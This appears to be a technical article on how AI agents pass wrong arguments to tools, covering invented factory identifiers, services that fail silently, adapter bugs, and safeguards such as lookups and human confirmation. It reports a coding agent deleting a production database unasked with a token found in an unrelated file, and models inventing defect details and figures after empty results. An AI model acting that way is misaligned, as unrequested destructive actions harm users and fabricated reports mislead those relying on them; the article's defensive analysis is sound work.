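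Syntax errors did not increase significantly as the servers changed, but planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35 percent. The shares of the two argument classes appear only in a chart, and the discussion gives no number for semantic errors. The syntax result makes sense because the agents always had the current schema. A harness that kept an outdated copy of the tool list would create the kind of mismatch that Xiong and colleagues produced with their false types.

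Judging by the published examples, the breakdown probably understates the role of arguments. In one task, a user wants high-speed train tickets from Hangzhou to Beijing. The ticket tool had gained two optional parameters, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`. GPT-5.4 set both to 0, so the tool searched for free tickets and found none. On the original server, the same model had found several trains. The researchers call this a reasoning error, but the model also supplied redundant optional arguments, and the call passed schema validation.

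In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to publish a web page with the five latest papers on a subject. After a change to the description of the tool that fetches web pages, the model added `abstracts=show` and `size=5` to the address of a search page. The request failed, and the model published a page that included papers from 2023. The researchers classify this as a planning error, though they also call the added values invalid. The tool takes the whole address as one string, so no check against the schema could have found the fault.

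It is unclear whether the new description caused that mistake, because the new wording mentioned a "configurable request body", which has little to do with the address, and the example compares only two runs. Across the whole benchmark, rewording a tool's description lowered the score by 0.81 points on average and adding a tool lowered it by 0.96, while removing parameters made almost no difference. These averages are rough because, when a server had undergone several changes, the researchers divided the loss equally among them.

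Accurate documentation can even lead an agent to choose a worse argument. In a third task, the user asked for the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original agent passed the names of the two cities and got all the trains between them. After a new parameter description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up one code for each city, passed `VNP` and `SHH`, and got only the trains between those two stations. Both codes were valid and came from a tool result, but the user had asked about the cities, and each has more than one station.

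## Invented identifiers in factory data: the Siemens experiment

The agent in the train task could look up its station codes, but an agent that can't may make one up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes such a case from a simulated factory at Siemens, the industrial technology company, and an experiment on preventing it.

### The bonding station

The simulated factory makes aircraft parts on a line of six stations, one of which bonds parts with adhesive. The agent had 12 tools for analysing the factory's data. Asked about defect reports at the bonding station, it gave the station as `BOND-1`, and the tool put that value into its database query:

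```sql
WHERE station_id = 'BOND-1'
```

The factory had no such station. Its stations had the codes S1 to S6, and bonding was S4. Searching a database for a nonexistent station doesn't cause an error, so the query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean that the station had no defects and reported excellent quality. In fact, bonding had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

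Chethan writes that the agent also cited breaches of the adhesive's curing temperature and presented a chart of failure modes. An empty result contains neither, so the agent must have made those up too. These details are puzzling because they don't fit well with a report of no defects.

The failure was silent partly because the tool returned the same result for a station with no defects as for a station that didn't exist. The tool could have distinguished the two cases by checking that the station existed before counting its defects.

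### A list built from the current configuration

Chethan's remedy is to give the model the valid codes and check every call against them. A developer could type the six codes into the schema as an `enum`, but that list would go out of date when the factory changed. Chethan's system instead builds the list from a configuration file that describes the factory's stations, products, suppliers and failure codes. For the aircraft line, the station parameter might look like this:

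```json
"station_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"],
  "description": "S1 CNC machining, S2 drilling, S3 riveting, S4 bonding, S5 non-destructive testing, S6 final assembly"
}
```

The names matter as much as the codes, because nothing about "S4" suggests bonding.

The system handles each call in three steps, which Chethan calls resolve, contextualize and annotate. The resolve step looks for the identifier in the configuration loaded when the call is made. If it isn't there, the query doesn't run, and the agent receives an error listing the valid codes. In Chethan's example, the agent then replaces `BOND-1` with `S4`. The contextualize step adds the configuration's information about the station, such as its failure codes, and the annotate step attaches that information to the result. The resolve step is enough to stop `BOND-1`. The annotate step could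 help when a code is valid but wrong, because an agent that asked about bonding might notice that the result is labelled "riveting".

The list has to be current. *Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), a companion paper on the same system, reports that after a switch from the aircraft factory to a pharmaceutical one, the system kept using a stored copy of the old list and rejected three valid failure codes. Clearing the stored copy at each switch fixed the problem. An old list can also accept a code but give the model the wrong name for it. This would happen with station S4, which exists in both factories but presses tablets in the pharmaceutical one.

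In the simulation, the list always agrees with the data because the same file produces both. A real factory may have several naming schemes and undocumented equipment, so someone would first have to work out which identifiers are valid. Chethan acknowledges that this is often harder than enforcing the list.

### Seventy-two calls with and without the list

Chethan wrote configurations for six simulated workplaces: aerospace, pharmaceutical, automotive, electronics and beverage factories, and a warehouse. Each ran for 30 simulated days to produce data. Chethan then wrote one request for each of the 12 tools and adapted it to each workplace, which made 72 requests. The requests used ordinary names such as "the bonding station", so the model had to supply the identifier.

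Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, handled all 72 requests under two conditions. In one, the identifier parameters accepted any text. In the other, they had lists of allowed values.

| Outcome | Free text | List of allowed identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated identifier | 31 (43%) | 0 (0%) |
| Empty result | 27 (38%) | 0 (0%) |
| Correct result | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

Chethan counted an identifier as fabricated if it was well formed but did not exist in the configuration or the database, so a guess that happened to match a real identifier would not count.

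Of the 31 fabrications, 18 were readable names in place of codes, such as `CNC-Bay-1` for `S1`. Another nine were generic labels like `Line-1`, and four imitated the format of real codes. For example, the model wrote `BOND-VOID-002`, while the nearest real failure code was `BND-VOID-001`.

Some of the invented identifiers were unnecessary. The expected calls to the two tools for engineering changes contain only a number of days, but in three of those 12 calls the model made up an identifier instead of leaving the parameter out.

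### What the model knew

In the free-text condition, neither the tool descriptions nor the system prompt listed any valid identifiers, and none of the 12 tools was for looking them up. Even a better model could not have known that the code for bonding was S4, so it could only have asked the user or admitted that it didn't know. The 43 percent therefore measures how often Qwen3-32B guessed when it lacked the information. It is little evidence of how often a model gets a code wrong when it has been given the code.

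With the lists, the model saw every valid identifier and the platform rejected any other value, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the enforcement. A third condition, with the identifiers in the parameter's description but no restriction on the value, would have separated the two. Chethan concedes that an ordinary `enum` would probably have prevented most of the fabrications without the rest of the system.

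The 0 percent follows from the design, because the platform checks each identifier before it runs the query. No invalid identifier can reach the database, whichever model writes the call. Chethan doesn't report whether the platform rejected any calls. When nothing enforces an `enum`, models occasionally use a value outside the list, as they did in 3 of 395 calls in *SilentProbe* (2026).

### Doubts about the 43 percent

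The 27 empty results make the fabrication rate uncertain. The table treats them as valid queries that found no data, but in the companion paper, Chethan attributes all 27 to fabricated identifiers. If so, the model fabricated identifiers in 58 of the 72 calls, or 81 percent. In the main paper, Chethan counts 27 empty results among the 31 fabrications and says the other four produced database errors. That would leave 27 calls in the table unexplained. Missing data is an unlikely cause, since the same requests never produced an empty result when the model had the lists. The true rate may therefore well be above 43 percent.

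None of the 14 correct results shows that the model can find identifiers. Eleven came from tools that needed none. In the other three, the model reused an identifier from a different workplace, which was still in the history because Chethan ran all six in one conversation.

Chethan warns against generalising the 43 percent to other models. A model that more readily asks for missing information would presumably fabricate less. Invented equipment identifiers also occur outside Siemens's simulation. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) lists them among the failures on AssetOpsBench, a maintenance benchmark based on cooling equipment in a real data centre. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru give no count, and they build the graph database they propose as a remedy.

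### A valid code for the wrong station

A closed list rules out `BOND-1`, but the agent can still ask about S3, the riveting station, when the user wants S4. The query would then return real defect reports from the wrong part of the line, which are harder to recognise as a mistake than an empty result.

The 100 percent could mean that the model chose the right station every time, or only that it always chose one that existed. Both papers report 72 correct results with the lists, but neither defines "correct". The standard may have been loose, because the three identifiers reused from other workplaces also counted as correct. Chethan recorded the expected arguments for each request, such as S4 for a question about bonding, so it was possible to compare the model's arguments with them. Chethan alone judged the quality of the answers, without outside experts or a formal scoring guide.

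Choosing the right station should be easy when there are six named stations and the request is clear. It is harder when no entry fits, for example if a user asks about the painting station in a factory that has none. For such cases, the list would need a "not specified" option like the one in Tzanis and Klontzas's system. Chethan's requests didn't test this because they were all routine questions with a known answer.

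Other experiments show that many valid calls can be wrong. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, write calls to a calendar tool for 200 requests. When the prompt only described the format, every call was valid and 91.5 percent were correct. When constrained decoding enforced the schema, every call was still valid but only 48.0 percent were correct, a drop that a log of validity alone would have missed. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. Larger models may not have this problem, and the errors were in a number rather than a choice from a list.

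*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes an example in which the decoder allowed only the values listed in an `enum`, and the model picked one that differed from the reference answer.

### Lists too long for a schema

Five of Chethan's six configurations had six stations, and the beverage factory had 14. Real plants can have thousands of pieces of equipment. Chethan asserts that models choose just as accurately from longer lists, but the experiment doesn't test that.

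Very long lists also run into technical limits. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI allows at most 1,000 `enum` values in its structured outputs and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120. Xu and Bouyarmane developed a faster way to restrict a model's output to a long list and tried it on all 74,719 codes in a US catalogue of diagnoses. The method guarantees that the output is on the list, but the model's accuracy was 0 percent on the diagnosis codes and 4 percent on a list of 1,500 made-up product names.

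The usual alternative is to search first and let the model choose from a few results. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues tested this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026). They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models wrote codes from memory for phrases already marked in the text, 14 to 19 percent of the codes did not exist in the current US edition.

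In the tests without a search, about 4 to 5 percent of the different codes the models produced were real but retired, so a check against an outdated list would have passed them. Most of the other invalid codes had a wrong check digit, a final digit calculated from the rest of the code. Software can catch that mistake without a list, but few factories are likely to have station codes with a check digit.

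In the search condition, the model picked out phrases, a program found the five catalogue entries with the most similar names, and the model chose one. This almost eliminated nonexistent codes. GPT-5.2 produced none and the two Claude models produced one each. But the models found only 23 to 25 percent of the codes in the answer key. A model can't choose the right code if the search doesn't return it, and the model may also have overlooked some phrases that it should have searched for.

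That figure may be too low. Born and colleagues work for a company with a competing product, and they used that product to revise the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours the product. They also did not try to tune the search. Neither problem affects the count of nonexistent codes, since anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code is in it.

In a large factory, an agent could search for "bonding", receive a few matching codes, and put one in its call. The harness could then quickly check that code against the full equipment list, even if the list had 10,000 entries. The schema wouldn't need an `enum`, so the providers' limits wouldn't apply. The search results should include each station's name and location, because a plant with three bonding stations has three valid codes, and the agent may have to ask the user which station they mean.

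## Services that accept wrong values without an error: the SilentProbe study

A harness can check an equipment code only if it has the list of equipment. Many outside services accept only certain values for a parameter but don't list them in their schema, and some return a normal-looking result when given any other value. *SilentProbe*, published in August 2026, opens with four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The calls differ only in how they specify the person's seniority and company size.

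| Call | Company size (`employees_range`) | Job level (`seniority`) | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

All four calls returned the status code for success and no error message. The service's term for a vice president is `vp`, and it expects a comma in the range. The second call uses a reasonable synonym, which passes a schema check because the schema lists `seniority` as a plain string. The empty result makes it look as if companies with 51 to 200 employees have no vice presidents.

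The third call has a hyphen instead of a comma, so the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Only 28,417 people match the correct range, so about 82 percent of these results don't meet the user's condition. An agent might doubt an empty result but has little reason to doubt one with this many records.

### Comparing three calls

The researchers wrote a program that looks for such failures automatically. For each parameter, it makes three kinds of call:

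1. a base call without the parameter
2. the base call with a valid value added
3. the base call with an altered value added

It reduces each result to the number of records and the identities of the first five, then compares them.

| Result of the altered call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rejected with an error | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | Correct: the service recognised the altered value |
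| Empty, although the valid value returned records | Silent empty |
| Same as the base call | Silent drop: the service ignored the parameter |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the service gave the value another meaning |

In the opening example, call 4 is the base call for the range, call 1 has the valid value and call 3 has the altered value. Calls 3 and 4 return the same count, so the verdict for the altered range is a silent drop. The verdict for `vice_president` is a silent empty.

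The altered values imitate mistakes that a model might make. They include synonyms such as `japanese` for `ja`, hyphens in place of underscores, numbers outside a limit and misspelled parameter names.

This kind of comparison comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester may not know how many albums a music search should return, but adding a filter should never increase the number. Segura, Parejo and colleagues applied 60 such rules to Spotify and YouTube in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*. A Spotify search for "banana boat" returned 35 albums, but 45 when restricted to albums playable in Spain. A YouTube search within 100 kilometres of New York returned a video from 212 kilometres away. These searches used valid arguments, so a service can return wrong results even when the agent has made no mistake.

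Segura and colleagues worked out their rules by hand for each service, while the SilentProbe program derives its calls from the schema and a short list of synonyms. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes another way to automate the work, in which language models read a service's specification and write the tests.

Live data can change between two calls, which could look like a failure, so the program makes each base call twice. One query returned 3,216,043 records the first time and 3,216,042 the second. The researchers discarded 37 altered calls to five services whose base results differed between the two calls, including 17 that they had first scored as silent coercion.

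The study also excluded 42 of the 135 parameters tried because even the valid value left the result unchanged. The service may always ignore some of these, so the study probably undercounts silent drops. A drop is especially hard to establish when the result set is small, because a working filter may happen to exclude nothing. In a separate check of 19 free-text parameters, nine seemed to have no effect, but the evidence was conclusive for only two. Those two each had more than 246 million records, while the other seven had between 2 and 50 records.

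The program can't detect a fourth kind of silent failure, the semantic downgrade, in which the agent weakens the user's request to fit the values it knows about. A car-sales service described its `condition` parameter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible listings. The service handled `used` correctly, so comparing calls doesn't reveal the mistake. As with the May report, a checker would also need the user's request.

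### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

The researchers sent their altered calls through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface. Monid publishes a schema for each service and checks calls against it before passing them on. After exclusions, the study had 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The service recognised the altered value in 47 of them, and the table shows the other 172.

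| Where the rule appeared | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema, in a form software can check | 111 | 0 |
| Only in the description | 17 | 44 |

The zero is mostly due to the set-up, because Monid's own check produced 110 of the 111 errors and those calls never reached a vendor. The result confirms that a schema check stops values that break the schema, as Gecko's check did, but it doesn't show how the vendors would have handled the same values.

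The 44 silent failures are more informative, because in each case Monid's check passed the call and the vendor accepted it. They make up 72 percent of the 61 calls, but that figure is a poor estimate for services in general. The researchers chose services that only read data and cost at most two cents per call, and for which they could construct a valid call. The total also depends heavily on a few vendors, with three accounting for 35 of the 64 silent failures in a breakdown apparently made before some exclusions.

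All four authors are affiliated with Monid. They point out that the findings are unflattering to Monid's vendors rather than favourable to Monid. But they recommend a complete schema with a check in front of the service, and Monid already provides that check. They have published an identifier for every call, which others can use to retrieve the original result.

Monid's check also let some undeclared parameters through. The researchers sent one to each of five services. One call failed, and the other four services ignored the parameter and returned normal results. A service could therefore ignore an invented parameter such as `dpi` without returning an error.

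Some developers choose to ignore unknown fields. *BatchDAG* (2026) describes a system for analysing company data, in which the planning model often adds nonexistent fields such as `output_mode` and `max_tokens`. The system removes them, so a harmless invented field doesn't stop the analysis. But if the model invented a date filter, the analysis would cover every date without the user knowing. A safer design would also tell the agent which fields it had removed.

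### How often schemas leave out the rules

To find out how common the problem might be, *SilentProbe* examined 2,501 public OpenAPI documents containing 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5 percent of the parameters had an `enum`, and 15.2 percent had any constraint that software could check (an `enum`, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit).

The other 84.8 percent are not all faulty. A search box, for example, needs no list of allowed values. Data types also don't count as constraints in the audit, so a page number with the type `integer` and no limits falls in this group, even though a schema check would reject text there.

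In 40.1 percent of the public documents, the prose stated at least one rule that was missing from the schema. The figure for Monid's services was 20.9 percent, but the two are hard to compare. A public document averages about 288 parameters, compared with about four for a Monid service, so it has many more chances to contain a gap.

The gap is rarer when measured per parameter. A list of accepted values appeared only in prose for 0.3 percent of public parameters and 2.4 percent of Monid's. The researchers suggest that software generates many public documents from a service's code and copies the `enum` automatically, while people write the descriptions for agents by hand. If so, tools made for agents may have this fault more often than ordinary web services.

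### Twelve models and an incomplete list

In the next experiment, 12 models from eight families received a people-search tool and requests such as "Find engineers at US companies". The tool's parameters for email status, seniority and department were plain strings in the schema, but some of their descriptions gave more information than others.

The descriptions of email status and seniority listed all the accepted values. The models' calls failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. The models correctly wrote `valid` when the user asked for verified email addresses, and usually `executive` for vice presidents.

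The description gave only one of the 18 accepted department values, `executive`, as an example. All 88 of the models' calls failed because they used values such as `engineering`, which returned no one. The accepted terms are also hard to guess. The service accepts `hr` but returns nothing for `human_resources`, and accepts `communication` but not `communications`. Terms also vary between services. This one returns nothing for `vp`, the correct value in the opening example.

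The researchers deliberately chose requests whose obvious wording was not on the list of accepted values, so 88 of 88 is not the failure rate for ordinary searches. A request for marketing staff would have worked, because `marketing` is on the list. The result shows that switching models doesn't help when the list is missing, because models tended to make the same guesses. Their 815 tool calls contained only 44 distinct calls to the service.

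The researchers then found the accepted values by trying many terms, and listed them in an `enum`. With no other change, silent failures on the department parameter fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

Despite that zero, the models may still have chosen the wrong department. None of the accepted terms printed in the paper means engineering, so a model asked for engineers may have had to use a term like `it` or `product`. The search would then return people, perhaps the wrong ones, and the comparison of calls would not detect the error. On the car-sales service, the `enum` did prevent downgrades because it listed `cpo`. Across that service and one for synthetic voices, downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

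The voice service gave no list of languages and returned nothing for full names such as "English". The models avoided the problem without help by writing `en`, a standard code. A missing list is harmless if the values are common knowledge. These tests covered only three vendors, so they give little idea of how often each situation occurs.

A benchmark with simulated tools would probably miss the failed department searches. If an agent searched for `engineering`, Gecko might well return a few invented engineers.

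The remedy also works only if the `enum` reaches the model. In a bug report titled *MCP tool input schemas are stripped of type/enum/default*, a user of the chat application BoltAI described how the application received a `format` parameter with the values `json` and `text` from an MCP server, but dropped the list and sent the parameter to the model as a plain string.

### What users heard after an empty result

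The researchers also ran 192 complete exchanges, in which the model received the service's real response, could search again, and then answered the user. Ninety-four ended with an empty result that did not reflect the real world. A different model classified the answers.

In 41 percent of the 94 cases, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without any caveat. One Google model, asked how many people work in engineering at US companies, answered that there were none. In 12 percent of cases, the agent invented a figure. A Mistral model estimated that there were 5 to 7 million engineers, although the tool had returned nothing.

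Most of the answers included a caveat. One Anthropic model told the user that the department value might need to be different, but did not try another. The reported detection rate of 12 percent matches the 11 exchanges in which the model searched again with a different value, so it seems to exclude models that noticed a possible problem but only mentioned it.

None of the 11 retries succeeded. When looking for information security staff, models tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`. Another model tried `engineering` twice, then removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records of people in every department. It then tried `technology`. The paper lists only seven of the 11 retries.

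The researchers recommend repeating an empty search without the filter. Repeating a search this way is a good test for an ignored filter, because the two counts will match. It is weaker evidence when the filtered search returns nothing, because the term may be unknown to the service or may just have no matches. For example, a count of zero engineers is implausible among 42 million people but possible at a company of 12. If the agent can't find a value that works, it should tell the user that it couldn't apply the filter rather than present the unfiltered records as the answer.

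### Models that fill in every parameter

The people-search service had 20 parameters, but the researchers reduced the tool to three because some models filled in fields whose values they could not know. One of these fields was the pagination cursor, a code that a service returns with one page of results so that the caller can request the next. Any cursor a model supplies before the first search is made up, because the service has not returned one yet.

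In 751 calls with all 20 parameters available, two models filled in such a field every time, while five never did. One model put `*` in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the documentation didn't mention the symbol. The tasks needed three parameters, but the calls had 5.4 on average and 17 at most. One of the extra parameters, whatever its value, made the service reject even an otherwise correct search. When the tool had only the three relevant parameters, the average fell to exactly 3.0.

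A model that avoids adding unnecessary arguments may also leave out necessary ones. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) reports both kinds of error for web requests written by language models. On one measure, the five setups that added no unnecessary arguments had missing-argument rates of 55 to 64 percent. The two setups that added the most had unnecessary-argument rates of 27 and 31 percent and missing-argument rates of 4 and 7 percent. Removing irrelevant parameters from the tool avoids this trade-off because the model has fewer fields to judge.

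Some interfaces require a model to include every field, as OpenAI's strict mode does, so a count of overfilled parameters should leave out fields set to `null`.

### Adapters that change the arguments

In the cases so far, the service received the arguments as the model wrote them. Many agents also have an adapter, which is code that parses the model's output, fills in defaults and converts values before it runs the tool. An adapter can turn a correct argument into a wrong one.

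Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined this code in 40 open-source agents that operate web pages, desktop programs or phones. They collected 335 failures. In a quarter of the agents, the adapter changed or lost an argument's meaning at least once. Their averages imply about 17 such failures.

In one application, the model's call specified a scroll of 200 pixels, but the adapter replaced that number with a system value of 500, so the page scrolled past the target. In another, the adapter expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. A third sent the web page a placeholder instead of the CAPTCHA text. The errors in the scrolling and search cases would not appear in a log of the model's calls.

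Adapters also reject calls whose meaning is clear. One crashed on the coordinates `x=331 y=79` because it required a comma between them. Another failed when the model put formatting marks around its JSON. Shao and colleagues found mismatches between the model's output and the expected format in 63 percent of the applications. A benchmark might count these mismatches as malformed calls by the model, although a more tolerant parser would have accepted some of them.

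Screen coordinates are especially vulnerable because the picture the model sees may differ in size from the real screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819 on models with the lower image limit. Suppose a button is at (1440, 810) on the screen. The model sees it at about (1092, 614) and returns those coordinates. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* instructs developers to scale such values back up:

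$$
x_{\text{screen}} = 1092 \times \frac{1920}{1456} = 1440
$$

If the harness skips this step, it clicks 348 pixels too far left and 196 pixels too high. A range check won't catch the error because the wrong coordinates are still inside the screen.

Such failures often produce no error. Of the 335 cases that Shao and colleagues collected, 119 led to wrong behaviour without any signal that would stop the agent. These counts don't show how often adapters cause failures in general, because the researchers searched specifically for faults in the tool code. They began with 99 confirmed faults, then looked for each one in the other 39 applications.

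The SilentProbe study also includes a program that scans an agent's source code for missing checks. In 20 other applications, it found 86 of 112 known faults, including every one where an adapter changed an argument's meaning. It also raised 64 false alarms, so a developer would have to review each warning.

The software that runs a model can affect the model's tool calls. Moonshot AI's own service recorded no schema errors in 1,286 calls by its Kimi K2 model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a developer at first got far worse results when running the same model on vLLM, a widely used program for hosting models. Moonshot now tests other hosts of its models, including for schema accuracy, as it explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. An error rate measured on one host may therefore not apply to the same model on another.

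### When the interface is at fault

*SilentProbe* argues that a model is not at fault when it sends a reasonable term that the service does not use. That is fair for the first search for engineers, because neither the schema nor the description listed the accepted values. But the model is at fault for inventing a figure of 5 to 7 million engineers after it received an empty search result. The made-up cursors are also mostly the models' fault, because other models left the same field empty.

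A developer can settle many cases by logging each call twice, once as the model wrote it and once as the tool received it. If the arguments differ, the adapter changed them. If they match, the developer can check whether the correct value appeared anywhere the model could read it, such as the schema, the request or an earlier result. If it did, the model made the mistake. If it didn't, the developer needs to add the value or give the agent a way to look it up.

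Sometimes the value can reasonably be considered correct, but the server mishandles it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* describes a server that stored notes under addresses with hyphens, such as `part-of`. It also accepted requests with an underscore, `part_of`, but returned nothing for them even though matching notes existed. To fix the search properly, the server has to convert both forms to the same address; changing the model or the tool description would not be enough.

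Responsibility can also be shared, as in two complaints about the code editor Cursor, whose agent calls MCP tools through a general tool named `CallMcpTool`. In *CallMcpTool schema omits arguments, but runtime accepts it*, a user reported that the schema shown to the agent had no field for a tool's arguments, although the editor accepted one. A reply to a similar complaint, *allMcpTool schema missing arguments field causes agents to call MCP tools*, said that the schema did include the field, but as optional, and that the model sometimes left it empty. If the reply is right, the model omitted the arguments, but the schema allowed this even for tools that can't run without them.

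## Acting on the wrong record: a deleted production database and checks of the final state

A wrong identifier in a call that changes or deletes something can do more damage than a wrong search term, which produces a wrong answer that the user may still question. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor's, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, which does not operate Cursor.

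### The call and its argument

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account a day later as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used a shell command to send Railway this request:

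```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request's only argument is the volume's identifier, which Crane published in shortened form. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and describes the target as a production volume.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume's identifier. This explanation is weak evidence of what the agent had assumed, because the agent wrote it after the deletion and may have produced a plausible story instead of the real cause.

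Neither account shows where the agent got the identifier. It may have confused the production volume's identifier with that of a staging volume. Or it may have deleted the volume it meant to, without knowing that production depended on it. The agent's earlier calls would probably show which happened, but neither Crane nor Railway has published them.

### What Railway recovered

Crane wrote his post before Railway had recovered anything, and the two accounts differ on several points.

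| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Gave full access, as every Railway token does | Gave full access, but narrower tokens were available |
| Backups | Were in the deleted volume and went with it | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps copies off site |
| Data | Three months of records missing | All recovered |

The later reports support Railway's account of what happened to the data. According to Good Morning America, Crane said on Sunday 26 April that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. But customers had spent Saturday without their booking records while Crane rebuilt them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

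Both accounts are partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. He acknowledges that Railway's site didn't make the choice obvious. Crane had created his token to manage web domains, and he wanted tokens that allow only certain operations. Abdelwahab lists only one option with permissions that detailed, and it is for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

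### A wrong object or missing safeguards

If the agent's own explanation is accurate, the incident can be treated as a wrong-object error, because the agent meant to affect staging but its argument pointed to production. Looking up the volume's environment would have exposed the difference. However, the deletion would have been wrong even on a staging volume, because the task didn't call for a deletion.

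Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. On this reading, the wrong argument was only the last step. A token for managing domains could delete any volume in the account, and the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway knew about this difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the window covered only dashboard deletions.

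The case for missing safeguards is stronger, because both companies agree on what the token could access and that the deletion was immediate, while the source of the identifier remains unknown. Both readings could be true, and a lookup would have helped under either if it had listed every environment that used the volume.

### Why ordinary checks pass the call

A schema check can't stop this call because the identifier has the right form. The agent also sent the request through a shell, so a check on the agent's own tool would probably have received only a line of text.

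An existence check catches a misspelled file path, but it can't stop a harmful deletion either, because a deletion can do harm only if its target exists. A live list of valid identifiers, like the one that stopped `BOND-1` in the Siemens factory, would have included the production volume.

Written instructions also failed, since a model can read a rule and still send a call that goes against its purpose. The agent's explanation cited a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting company, but its purpose was clear.

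### Lookup, preview and confirmation

A program can do the lookup that the agent skipped. In the Python sketch below, `get_volume` reads the volume's details from the hosting service, and `person_approves` sends a question to a person the agent can't control.

```python
def check_volume_delete(volume_id, allowed_environment):
    volume = get_volume(volume_id)
    if volume.environments != {allowed_environment}:
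        return f"{volume.name} is used by {volume.environments}"
    question = f"Delete {volume.name} and its {volume.backups} backups?"
    if not person_approves(question):
        return "nobody approved the deletion"
    return None  # the deletion can go ahead
```

The developer sets `allowed_environment` to `staging` when the task starts, because a confused agent might choose the wrong value here too. The check then rejects production volumes and volumes that staging and production share. For customer records, the equivalent check looks up the owner of an order and compares it with the customer in the conversation.

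The question to the user includes the number of backups because a preview should cover everything the call will change. A person who sees only `3d2c42fb-...` can't tell which volume it is. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and shows them in this kind of preview before the user applies them.

In a later complaint, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed both changes marked as discarded, so neither had taken effect. If the bot was right, the agent had proposed a destructive change, and the preview step kept it from reaching the database.

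Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. A `confirm` parameter would not achieve this, because the agent could set it to `true`. Asking about every call would train people to approve without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo.

These checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway, so a check inside a separate "delete volume" tool would never have run. Putting the check in the hosting service is safer. A token restricted to staging would also have blocked the deletion of a production volume, whatever route the agent took.

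Railway has since added the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too, so a wrong deletion can be undone if somebody notices in time. An agent can still pass the wrong volume's identifier to a predefined tool in Railway's MCP server, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Comparing the database before and after a run

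The loss of PocketOS's database was obvious without a special check, but a refund on the wrong order is much easier to miss. To find such mistakes, some benchmarks ignore the agent's tool calls and compare the database after the run with the one the task should have produced.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply this method to 224 tasks in copies of four services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that calls the services. The benchmark saves every table before and after the run, then sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows:

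$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{added} &= \{a \in A : k(a) \notin k(B)\} \\
\text{deleted} &= \{b \in B : k(b) \notin k(A)\} \\
\text{modified} &= \{(b, a) \in B \times A : k(a) = k(b),\ a \neq b\}
\end{aligned}
$$

$B$ and $A$ are the sets of rows before and after the run, and $k$ gives a row's primary key, the identifier that the row keeps when its contents change. The first two lines compare keys because comparing whole rows would also count a modified row as one deletion and one addition.

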